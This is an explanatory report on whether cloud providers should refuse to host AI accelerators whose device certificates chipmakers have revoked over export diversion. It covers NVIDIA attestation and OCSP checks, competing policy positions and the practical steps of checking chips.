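# Cloud providers refusing to host revoked AI accelerators

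## Chip identity, revocation and the companies that rent out accelerators

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built for AI computation. The most familiar example, NVIDIA's H100, is a GPU, a type of chip originally designed for graphics. Many of the firms and researchers who use accelerators own none and rent them by the hour or month from a cloud provider, a company that runs the machines and sells access over a network.

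The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022. Some chips still reach China, or other places and users that their export authorisation does not allow, and these are called diverted accelerators. A chip's maker can already revoke the credentials of a particular chip, declaring that it no longer stands behind them. If makers did this to diverted accelerators, and cloud providers then refused to rent out, connect or house any chip with revoked credentials (provider refusal), a diverted accelerator would be worth less to whoever held it.

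### A key inside the chip

A chip proves its identity with a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The private key stays secret inside the chip, which uses it to produce signatures. The public key can be shared freely because it lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them forge one.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, describes how the company gives each H100 its own identity. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each chip's fuses, which the factory can write only once. It keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. A signed record called a device certificate ties the key to NVIDIA as the maker. A user can read the certificate from the chip or fetch it from an NVIDIA service using an identifier embedded in the chip.

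Anyone can copy a certificate, so the chip must also show that it holds the matching private key. It does this through attestation. The checking party sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report on its firmware (the low-level software it runs) that includes the number. An earlier report can't be reused because it would contain the wrong number. The H100 generates a second key at every full reset, certifies it with the burned-in key, and signs the report with the second key.

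A good attestation reply identifies the chip and shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA product running firmware NVIDIA recognises. NVIDIA describes the purpose of attestation in much the same terms. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields of an attestation result, includes fields for the hardware model, driver version and certificate status, but none for the country the chip is in or the company that bought it.

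Each device's certificate is the last in a chain. The maker uses a root key to sign intermediate certificates, then uses the intermediate keys to sign further certificates, down to the individual device. NVIDIA describes such a chain for one of its switch trays, with a separate issuing certificate for each manufacturing facility, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives the length of a GPU's chain as five certificates. A GPU fails the check if any certificate in its chain has been revoked. A maker can therefore revoke a single chip's certificate, or revoke an intermediate certificate and make all the chips under it fail, whoever owns them.

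A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, describes how a data-centre operator, or a tenant leasing a machine, could also issue its own certificate for a device on arrival. The operator relies on the maker's certificate only then, and afterwards checks the device against its own. This is partly to protect the operator if someone breaks into the maker's certificate system. The draft does not cover revocation, but the approach complicates provider refusal, because the operator would miss a later revocation by the maker unless it checked with the maker again.

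### Labels, keys and registries

People use "the chip's identity" for three different records, and the differences matter a good deal here.

The crudest way to identify a chip is by the serial number on its label, which anyone can peel off and replace. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of two H100 cards tries to work out from a device code and some warranty stickers whether the cards are counterfeit or refurbished. The device code looks suspicious to the owner, and so do the stickers, because the owner believes, partly from pictures and videos online, that a factory-sealed card should have none. The cards otherwise look fine. A respondent recommends running attestation instead, with the card in confidential-computing mode and in a server whose processor supports that mode. A pass would show "to a degree of certainty" that the chip is genuine.

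The key in the fuses is a cryptographic identity, and it is much harder to move to another chip because an attacker would have to extract it from the silicon. That is difficult but perhaps not impossible, since Nertney excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that the H100's confidential mode addresses.

An entry in an ownership registry is a record-keeper's statement about who holds a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists an international registry of AI chips among the mechanisms that governments might consider. A registry's accuracy depends on the reports it receives. If an owner sells a chip without reporting the sale, the entry will be out of date, even though the key inside the chip is still valid.

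In practice, the possession record is the weak one. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that exporters and US officials could not reliably tell who held an accelerator after export. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes much the same gap sixteen months later. Export controls rely on someone being able to verify the user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but they provide no means of doing either.

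Revocation acts on a key, so anyone who wanted to revoke a diverted accelerator would have to connect evidence of the diversion to a particular key. An investigator might start with serial numbers from a seized invoice, and the maker would then have to look up in its factory records which keys went into those chips.

### What revocation is for now

Revocation is a published declaration that a device certificate must no longer be trusted. NVIDIA's service for checking the status of H100 certificates became generally available in July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. It uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which reports a certificate as good, revoked or unknown, as described in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.

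Revocation is a security measure. If an attacker gets a chip's private key, another machine can impersonate that chip and collect any confidential data a customer sends to it. Revoking the chip's certificate warns customers not to trust it. When a GPU's certificate chain fails the revocation check, NVIDIA advises the user to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. If the revoked certificate belongs to a driver or firmware, the user has to switch to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked. The website of NVIDIA's device identity service (NVIDIA, 2023) has one entry under its heading for reporting issues, "Report Compromise".

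An attestation result can also carry a reason for the revocation. The standard internet list of reasons, which Docs.rs' *Enum RevocationReason* reproduces, includes compromised keys, superseded certificates, temporary holds and withdrawn privileges, but not theft, smuggling or export violations. "Privilege withdrawn" looks like the nearest fit for a diverted accelerator. A hold might suit one still under investigation, and NVIDIA already provides for a separate warning when a certificate is on hold.

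A revoked chip can still run. NVIDIA advises against using a revoked device, which would be unnecessary if revocation disabled it. Nertney explains that the H100 also has an ordinary operating mode in which none of the confidential-computing protections are active. Preventing a chip from running without permission would require a different mechanism, such as the offline licensing CNAS describes, in which a chip uses up a licence as it computes and then slows down or stops. But when the working paper came out in December 2024, no widely deployed technology could prevent an unauthorised user from running an exported accelerator. Revoking a certificate therefore has consequences only where somebody checks its status and acts on the result, which is why the companies that house the chips matter.

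### Revoking a chip because of who has it

Using revocation against diverted accelerators would change what "revoked" means. At present it means that users should not rely on what the chip reports about itself. A diverted accelerator may still have a secret key, authentic firmware and truthful signed reports, and the objection is to who holds it. A maker that revoked such a chip would be using a security warning system to impose a penalty.

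If a hospital processes patient data on a rented accelerator and the chip's certificate is revoked, it needs to know whether the data are at risk. They may be if the chip's key has leaked, but not if the certificate was revoked only because the chip was diverted under an earlier owner. The reason field could record the difference, but only if makers filled it in consistently, and issuers of website certificates have not always done so. *CA/Revocation Reasons*, a page from Firefox's developer, Mozilla, records that some issuers gave no reason codes, some gave the same code for every revocation, and some revoked certificates without first telling the holders. Mozilla responded with a closed list of permitted reasons. A scheme for diverted accelerators would presumably need something similar, along with a way for innocent buyers to appeal.

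Revocation could also make diverted chips harder to find. One of the mechanisms CNAS favours is location verification, in which servers in known places exchange short messages with a chip and use the delay to calculate its maximum distance from them. If such a system used the chip's key to identify which chip was replying, revoking the key's certificate would make the reply untrusted when investigators most needed to rely on it. A chipmaker could avoid this by leaving the certificate valid and publishing a separate list of diverted chips, which would have much the same practical effect for a cloud provider.

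As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any government or chipmaker revokes device certificates because of diversion, and no known law or published scheme requires cloud providers to refuse revoked accelerators. Such revocations may still happen without public notice. People can query NVIDIA's status service only about certificates they already have, so outsiders have no ready way to count revocations or study the reasons for them. But a penalty that nobody has announced can hardly deter anyone. Providers could use existing machinery to refuse diverted accelerators, but the arguments for and against doing so concern a policy that nobody is known to have tried.

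### Who houses the chips, and who owns them

"Cloud provider" covers several kinds of business, and refusal would mean something different in each.

Hyperscalers are the few very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They buy accelerators in great numbers and own most of what they rent out, though they may also lease capacity from others. For them, refusing to host revoked accelerators mostly means not renting out chips they own.

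Neoclouds are smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators; CoreWeave is the best known. They usually own their chips but often buy them with borrowed money, so a lender may have a claim on the hardware. A neocloud that takes a revoked chip out of service may still owe payments on it while it sits idle.

A marketplace such as Vast.ai matches customers with other people's machines. The owner may be a professional data-centre firm or a hobbyist with a few cards. The marketplace can remove a listing, but the owner still has the accelerator and can offer it elsewhere.

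Colocation landlords, of which Equinix is a large example, rent out space, power and cooling. The tenant owns the machines and controls their software, and the landlord may never log in to them. To refuse revoked accelerators, the landlord would have to turn away a tenant's equipment or cut off its power, based on a check that the landlord may be unable to run.

These roles overlap. A neocloud can rent space from a colocation provider and sell its capacity through a hyperscaler, in which case three companies are involved with the same accelerator but only one owns it.

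All of this matters most for chips that makers sell outright. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and keeps most of them in its own data centres, where customers rent time on them. Because Google designs, owns and hosts these chips, it doesn't need a public revocation list to identify them. CNAS notes that Google already verifies remotely that nobody has compromised the chips running in its data centres. Diversion would become a more serious concern if Google placed many TPUs in other companies' buildings.

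### A thousand second-hand accelerators

In a hypothetical case, a neocloud buys 1,000 used H100s from a broker. The serial numbers on the labels match the invoice. The previous owner named in the broker's papers no longer answers its email, and the neocloud finds no registry where it can look up the chips' history. Its engineers install the machines, run attestation on every accelerator, and find that 960 have good certificates and 40 have revoked ones. All 1,000 are genuine and run normally.

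The results give no reason for the 40 revocations. NVIDIA might have learned that the keys had leaked, or it might have revoked them by mistake. If makers had begun to revoke diverted accelerators, the 40 might also have been smuggled at some point before the broker got them. The neocloud cannot tell from the chips which explanation is correct.

The cost depends partly on how the 40 revoked chips are spread across servers. H100s commonly come eight to a server, so the purchase fills 125 servers. If the revoked chips arrived together, they fill five servers. If they are scattered one to a server, they affect 40 servers holding 320 accelerators, almost a third of the purchase, and the neocloud has to swap out individual chips or leave good ones idle. It could also demand a refund from the broker, ask NVIDIA for an explanation, rent the 40 to customers who never request attestation, or sell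 them to a buyer who does not check.

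## Four views on whether cloud providers should be the checkpoint

The neocloud that bought 1,000 used H100s can decide what to do with the 40 revoked ones. Hardly anyone has publicly debated whether it should have that choice. The closest debates are about how to regulate AI developers, whether chips should report their location, and whether Chinese companies may rent computing power they cannot buy.

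Those debates have produced four positions. Their proponents seldom mention certificates, so applying their arguments to revoked accelerators takes some inference. The positions overlap, and Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, helped write the main statements of two of them.

### Use the companies that already stand in between

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments should enforce AI rules partly through the companies that supply computing power. Regulators know little about how developers build the most advanced models, and they rely largely on developers' own reports. But those models need data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators, which cost so much to build that developers often rent. A few companies dominate the market for computing power on that scale. By working through them, a regulator can reach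 the developers of the most advanced models without burdening other cloud users.

The proposal would have providers protect models and data from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify who the customers are and some of what they do, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues think most of this is feasible because providers already hold billing records and basic technical data about how customers use the machines. A provider could probably use these to tell a large training run from other work and add up the computing it consumed. It could not yet confirm what data went into the training without seeing the customer's code and files.

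Companies in other industries already act as checkpoints. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding when the rules require it, and banks check their customers and act to stop illicit money flows. Some laws also require cloud companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

Heim and colleagues write about customers and their workloads, but much of their argument also applies to hardware. Looking up a certificate is simpler than classifying a training run. It also raises fewer privacy problems, because the provider examines its own machine and learns nothing about what the customer is doing.

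The comparison with airlines fits less well, because a neocloud that refuses a revoked accelerator is usually enforcing the rule against itself and losing the use of its own machine, whereas an airline that denies someone boarding loses a fare. Heim and colleagues address a similar problem with AI companies that run their own data centres. They want the same duties to apply there, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its usage internal. A government that relied on providers to refuse revoked accelerators would likewise need some way to check the providers.

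Supporters could add a registry, which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* as part of a system for halting dangerous AI training runs worldwide. The system would also include custody records for chips, checks on buyers and location checks after sale. Authorities could seize illicit chips and fine data centres that broke the rules.

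A natural next step would be for cloud providers to check the registry before they buy or install accelerators. With an accurate registry, the neocloud in the example could have looked up the serial numbers and declined the deal.

### Let the chipmaker verify its own products

NVIDIA set out its position under pressure from two governments. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers to track the location of advanced chips. That summer, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it described as serious security issues, including location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Within days, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

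In NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber rejects kill switches (controls that would let someone disable a chip remotely) and backdoors (hidden ways into a system). His main argument is that attackers could use such controls too, and that NVIDIA's GPUs run in MRI machines and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read the traffic. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and he adds that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

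He also objects on grounds of ownership, comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. He doesn't accept a phone's remote-wipe feature as a precedent, because the phone's owner controls it. He does support software that monitors and diagnoses GPUs with the user's knowledge and consent.

Later in 2025, NVIDIA was privately demonstrating software of roughly this kind. The optional software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, TRT World reported. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made the tool, by then called Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes the tool as largely opt-in until then.

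NVIDIA's account of the problem had changed too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that computers with NVIDIA chips had been smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also told the committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

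The November announcement does not give NVIDIA the power to disable a chip, so the two positions agree on that point. They differ on consent. A neocloud that depends on NVIDIA for its chips cannot realistically refuse NVIDIA's software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia, as saying his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

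There is a good practical case for giving this job to the chip maker. NVIDIA already holds the factory records and runs the certificate-status service, while a cloud provider sees only the machines in its own buildings. If a chip that NVIDIA sold to a firm in Malaysia turned up in a data centre somewhere else, the operator there might notice nothing odd, but a maker that collected reports from both places could see that the chip had moved.

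The maker can also penalize a customer by refusing to sell it more chips. Huang told the senators that NVIDIA's general counsel had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, on a no-sale list after the firm blocked some inspections of shipments. He added that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But a no-sale list only hurts a company that wants more chips from NVIDIA, and it doesn't affect chips already sold.

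Revocation would reach those chips, and it isn't a kill switch in Reber's sense because a revoked chip keeps running. But if every serious cloud company refused revoked chips, NVIDIA could remotely stop someone else's chip from earning money, which is uncomfortably close to the dealer with the remote control. An attacker who got into the revocation system could also take thousands of accelerators off the market in an afternoon.

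A defender of refusal could reply that each provider would still decide for itself, in the open, and could overrule a revocation that looked wrong. That is a real safeguard, but it would largely disappear if the law required providers to refuse. NVIDIA has not said whether it would revoke certificates over diversion. It also has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that fail to run Fleet Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

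### Check the customer instead

A chip can have a valid certificate and be located where its export licence allows, yet be used by a company that could not lawfully have bought it. No check on the chip would reveal the problem.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) is a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Infrastructure as a service means renting out computing power. Heim and Egan compare what a government can control when a company exports a chip with what it can control when a company rents one out. They argue that the government controls little about an exported chip beyond its first destination.

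A provider that rents out a chip can check who the customer is, see how much computing they buy, and end their access at any time. Heim and Egan therefore describe cloud access as the more precise tool. A government could tighten or relax the rules as risks changed, without having to recover any hardware.

They recommended know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The checks would apply to customers using enough computing to train a very large model, starting at 10^26 operations, a figure from a US executive order of that year. Above that threshold, providers would refuse service to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive controlled goods. Officials would also watch smaller purchases for large jobs split among several providers to stay under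 the threshold.

Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers at that stage. They thought it would take business from American cloud companies, push China to build up its own capabilities, and send demand to less regulated countries. If a serious danger appeared, providers could cut off access quickly.

Renting then became a large business. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them elsewhere. Builders put up data centres in Southeast Asia to serve them (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). In November 2026 BIS responded with the remote access rule, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

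BIS wants to ensure that its restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to a passage quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The reasoning is that stopping a company from buying chips, in order to deny it computing power, makes little sense if the company can rent the same power from a data center in Malaysia.

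BIS presents the rule as an extension of existing controls, but not everyone accepts this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from BIS that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. The rule is also less targeted than what Heim and Egan wanted in 2023, because it depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on whether the US government has listed that company.

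On this view, searching for revoked chips is a distraction. A smuggled accelerator used to read scans at a hospital in Singapore does less harm than a lawful one used to train a model for a foreign military. A provider with a limited compliance budget should spend it on finding out who its customers are.

The weakness is that customer checks only work at providers that carry them out. Someone who uses a smuggled chip in-house doesn't go through a cloud provider at all. Heim and Egan's own comparison shows how little anyone can do about a chip after export "at this stage", though they allow that mechanisms inside chips might one day change this. Combining revocation with refusal to host would be a modest step in that direction, since it would at least make a diverted chip harder to rent out.

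### Refusal would fall on the wrong firms

Trade associations have made the argument about cost most directly, though they were objecting to the Chip Security Act. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology lobby group TechNet and other groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They asked for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation and warned that the measures could cost too much and still miss their goals, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

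On this view, the providers that would check for revoked chips are the ones with lawyers, auditors and a direct relationship with NVIDIA, and they are the least likely to have bought smuggled hardware. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments are as large as 10,000 GPUs and go straight into a data centre, whose operator knows the chips were smuggled and has no reason to check them with NVIDIA.

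As a hypothetical example, suppose a careful provider runs 100,000 accelerators, ten of which were diverted, and makers mistakenly revoke one in every 2,000 of the rest. If the makers also revoked all ten diverted chips, the provider would find about 60 revoked chips, about 50 of them revoked by mistake. A lower error rate or a quick appeals process would help, but when diverted chips are rare, even a small error rate produces most of the refusals.

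The burden would probably fall most heavily on honest firms in suspect regions. Rudometkin told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening and background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the remote access rule, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". He said he was all for the safeguards if they got products to the right people, but he objected to the time they took. Delays matter to a small cloud company that has to repay a loan while its machines await clearance.

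China's objection is about trust. Its regulator has treated location tracking and remote shutdown in American chips as security problems, and would presumably see a revocation list the same way if a US company controlled it under pressure from the US government. Transformer warns that foreign buyers who distrust American chips might turn to suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and scale. It also notes that neither the Chip Security Act nor the usual method of checking location requires a kill switch. But that may not reassure a buyer in Jakarta if a decision in California can make its chips impossible to rent out.

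The governments of countries that host these data centres might also object, though Malaysia's, at least, has been working on a check of its own. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If host governments collect such records, the claim that local hosts will never check is harder to defend, though a government that keeps its own list may see less need for NVIDIA's.

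Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that verifying chips' locations only makes sense while the US government cares about restricting China's access, and that this might not last. The remote access rule is evidence against his forecast, but President Trump said in 2025 that he would permit exports to China of the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Whoever ran a scheme that revoked smuggled H200s would have to decide what to do about those chips once other buyers in the same country could buy the same model legally.

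### What the disagreement turns on

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its December 2026 hearing by naming three ways around US controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access. Hendrix (2026) reproduces his statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Providers' refusal to host revoked chips is aimed at smuggling. It might expose some intermediaries, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting a lawful chip remotely, so anyone who thinks most of the danger lies with cloud customers will see little value in it, whatever its other merits.

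Even people who worry about smuggled chips disagree about detection. A maker can revoke a chip only after someone discovers that it was diverted, and the provider must then be able to see the revocation. Huang placed the smuggling "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". If NVIDIA can't track its chips that far, it may have few revocations to publish.

Where the chips end up matters just as much. If most diverted accelerators sit in Chinese data centres whose owners use them directly, a refusal by clouds in other countries will barely affect those owners. If many are for rent in Southeast Asia, or pass through the second-hand market on their way elsewhere, refusal could cost their holders a lot of money.

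Providers' incentives are also in dispute. Heim and colleagues' case for giving providers legal duties assumes that they can be made to act against their customers. Getting providers to stop running their own revoked accelerators is harder, particularly for a neocloud in debt.

Intermediaries complicate all four positions. A provider may know only the reseller that bought its capacity, and a chipmaker may know only the first buyer of its chips. BIS wrote the remote access rule to cover access through an intermediary, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, but someone still has to identify the end user.

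Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on many governments adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. Heim and Egan give a similar warning about cloud customers. Chips can also move, but shipping a rack of servers is slower and more conspicuous than opening an account with another provider.

If only the largest clouds refused revoked accelerators, a smuggler would still have buyers, but fewer of them, and they might demand a discount. A 5% discount probably wouldn't stop the smuggler, but a 50% discount might make the trade unprofitable, depending on what the smuggler had paid for the chips and how badly the remaining buyers wanted them.

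## Whether a provider can tell that an accelerator is revoked

A provider can find out in about half a minute whether a recent NVIDIA accelerator is revoked. NVIDIA designed the check, called attestation, mainly for customers. In confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the company that runs the machine, the customer uses attestation to decide whether to trust the provider's hardware. A provider that wanted to refuse revoked chips would have to run the same check on its own machines.

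At least one GPU cloud provider already publishes instructions for checking whether a GPU has been revoked. Customers install NVIDIA's tools on a rented virtual machine, which takes two or three minutes, and then run a script that gathers evidence from each GPU and sends an OCSP query to NVIDIA. If the response is "revoked", the provider tells them to contact support and keep confidential data off the machine. This check happens after the rental has begun, whereas a provider that refused to host revoked chips would run it itself before offering the chip for rent.

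### From the challenge to the decision

The provider starts with an ordinary attestation, sending the accelerator a random number (32 bytes in NVIDIA's tools) and getting back a signed report and the chip's certificate chain. NVIDIA's report is a standard message from SPDM, an industry protocol used to identify hardware components to each other. The report contains measurements, which are digital fingerprints of the chip's firmware and settings.

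The provider's software checks the number and the signature, then follows the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root. The provider must already have a trusted copy of that root, because an impostor could supply a chain ending in its own root. NVIDIA's tools also compare the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver version.

A revoked chip can pass all of this, since its certificate still carries a valid signature. To check for revocation, the software has to send a certificate's identifier to NVIDIA's OCSP service, which returns a signed answer with the certificate's status, the time of that status and the time of the next update. The query can include a random number. If the answer repeats the number, the provider knows it isn't a replay of an old "good" answer from before the revocation.

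"Unknown" is the hardest of the three possible answers to interpret. Nexus, which makes certificate software, explains that the responder may not recognise the issuer or may have no revocation information for it. An unknown result could therefore come from a gap in records as easily as from a counterfeit.

A certificate that is "on hold" is temporarily revoked. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* lets whoever runs the check choose whether to accept such certificates. One of NVIDIA's command-line tools has a similar option for the certificates behind its firmware reference values. A provider might sensibly let a chip whose certificate is on hold keep running its current job but not assign it to a new customer.

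The provider needs the detailed results to make these distinctions. In version 2.0 of NVIDIA's result format, a single true-or-false field covers several problems, including a broken certificate chain, an expired certificate and a revoked one. Version 3.0 reports the certificate's status separately and adds the reason for any revocation. At least one of NVIDIA's tools still uses version 2.0 by default.

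Next, the provider matches the chip to its own inventory. NVIDIA's results include a unique identifier for each device, which the provider can record with the server, the slot, the purchase order and the serial number on the label. It should check that every chip in the inventory replies. If a server is supposed to hold eight accelerators and only seven reply, someone needs to look at the eighth. Someone should also investigate if two servers present the same device certificate.

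The last step is to admit the chip or quarantine it. The tool described in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* accepts a file of rules written by the provider and reports a failure when a chip doesn't meet them. NVIDIA's sample rules require secure start-up and disabled debugging features, and a provider could add one about revocation. Quarantine would mean taking the accelerator out of the rental pool while someone investigates, and keeping a record. That record could follow NVIDIA's (2026) requirements for cloud partners, under which an auditable record identifies who acted, what they did, to what, when and with what outcome.

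The neocloud with 1,000 used H100s would then put 960 into service and quarantine the other 40. Its engineers could do all of this with existing tools, as long as the chips were in the right mode.

### Which chips can answer

How well the check for revocation works depends on the chip's generation and on how the provider runs the chip. NVIDIA's generations include, from oldest to newest, Ampere (A100), Hopper (H100 and H200), Blackwell (B200), and Vera Rubin.

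NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with Hopper, and its status service launched with certificates for the H100. NVIDIA's attestation documents list Ampere as an accepted architecture, but a provider may not get a useful result from an Ampere chip such as the A100. Blackwell chips attested one at a time use the same procedure as Hopper chips, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

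On Hopper, the procedure depends on confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA advises users who can't retrieve a chip's certificates to make sure this mode is on. Most Hopper models can use it with recent enough firmware. NVIDIA gives minimum versions for the H100 and H200, and for the H800 and H20, which it designed for the Chinese market under earlier export limits.

Many providers have no other reason to turn the mode on. Customers can run their AI applications in it unchanged, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes substantial changes to the underlying software, including several layers of drivers. The server's processor must also support the mode. In one configuration that NVIDIA has validated, providers can't split a GPU into partitions or share it as a virtual GPU, which are both common ways to sell small amounts of computing power.

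Blackwell removes much of this difficulty. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the company's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can attest Blackwell and newer chips in ordinary mode. It also runs on Hopper machines, but without attestation. NVIDIA says the integrity checks run daily or on demand and return a pass or a fail. To act on revocation specifically, a provider would also need to know why a chip had failed.

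There is no clear sign that AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in accelerators, offers a public way to look up the status of each accelerator. A provider would need one to apply the same policy to AMD's accelerators. NVIDIA's setup guides mention an AMD technology called SEV-SNP, but it protects virtual machines on AMD's server processors and does not identify accelerators.

A provider therefore needs a rule for chips that cannot attest. Refusing them all would exclude its A100s and probably its AMD accelerators, nearly all of which are lawful, while admitting them all would give smugglers a reason to prefer older models. Asking for purchase records seems a reasonable compromise, though the provider would again be relying on the paperwork that attestation was supposed to improve on.

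### When to check

A provider that finds a revoked chip on delivery can still reject the shipment. It could also check before the chips leave the seller. NVIDIA's command-line tool can collect evidence on one machine and verify it on another, so the provider could send the seller a random number, get back signed evidence from every chip, and check whether any of the chips' certificates have been revoked before paying. The provider would have to repeat the check on arrival and compare the certificates, in case the seller shipped different chips.

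Accelerators need another check after a repair, since a technician may have replaced a board and the chip on it. Repairs can also cause false alarms. NVIDIA's diagnostics sometimes repair a Hopper GPU by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes its measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so the GPU fails attestation, as NVIDIA warned in an advisory. Its certificate is still valid, so a provider that quarantined every chip that failed attestation would wrongly quarantine some repaired GPUs.

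Start-up and the gap between customers are also convenient times to check, because nobody is using the machine. But some customers rent whole machines for months and control the software, so the provider may be unable to run anything on the server until they leave. Checking is also harder in confidential mode. According to Alibaba Cloud, the provider's software can do little to the GPU in this mode beyond resetting it, and applications inside the customer's protected environment request the attestation report.

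After attesting an accelerator and storing its certificate, a provider can check daily whether NVIDIA has revoked it without touching the customer's machine. The provider can send the OCSP query from another computer, because the query needs the chip's certificate but not the chip itself. The daily query would not reveal whether someone had swapped the chip since the last attestation, but a provider that controls its own building has other ways to notice a swap.

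In principle, the same method would work for Hopper chips in ordinary mode. The provider could attest each chip once in confidential mode when it arrived, then switch it to ordinary mode and keep checking whether the stored certificate had been revoked. The provider would need a test server with a suitable processor, but it wouldn't need to run all its servers in confidential mode.

A workable routine would be to attest every chip on delivery, after repairs and between customers, and to check the stored certificates for revocation daily.

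### When the status service does not answer

Sometimes the query fails because NVIDIA's service is down or a firewall blocks the request. The provider then has to decide whether to admit the chip without knowing if it has been revoked.

Browser makers have faced the same choice with the certificates that identify websites. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* explains why they disliked blocking a site whenever the status server failed to respond. The server would become a single point of failure for every certificate its operator had issued, and "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage". If every cloud provider refused every accelerator whose status NVIDIA's service couldn't confirm, a fault at NVIDIA could take much of the world's rented AI computing offline.

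If a provider admits chips when a revocation query gets no answer, it could block the queries to avoid discovering revoked chips and continue hosting them. If a law required the check, an inspector would have to look for records of completed checks, because the absence of "revoked" results would prove very little.

A cloud provider can compromise more easily than a browser, which must decide while someone waits for a page to load. The provider can keep chips that have never passed a revocation check out of service, because a day's delay to a new shipment is usually tolerable. Chips that passed recently can stay in service for a grace period, perhaps three days. After that, they can finish their current jobs but take no new ones. NVIDIA's remote attestation service uses separate error codes for a failed query, a revoked certificate and an unknown one, so software can apply a different rule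 to each.

Some apparent outages would result from how the provider had arranged its access to the attestation service. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services would require an access key, and that it would limit the rate of requests without one. The terms for the free research version (NVIDIA, 2025) exclude any service-level agreement and forbid use in production. NVIDIA requires a commercial licence to offer the software as part of a paid service. A small neocloud that built its refusal policy on the free version would be breaking the terms and could also have its queries slowed.

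A provider that verifies an accelerator locally still depends on NVIDIA to learn whether it is revoked. The setup in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* compares the evidence on the provider's own computer but gets the revocation status from NVIDIA's cloud. The local option in Intel's attestation service also relies on NVIDIA for certificate status. On a network with no outside connection, the revocation check times out.

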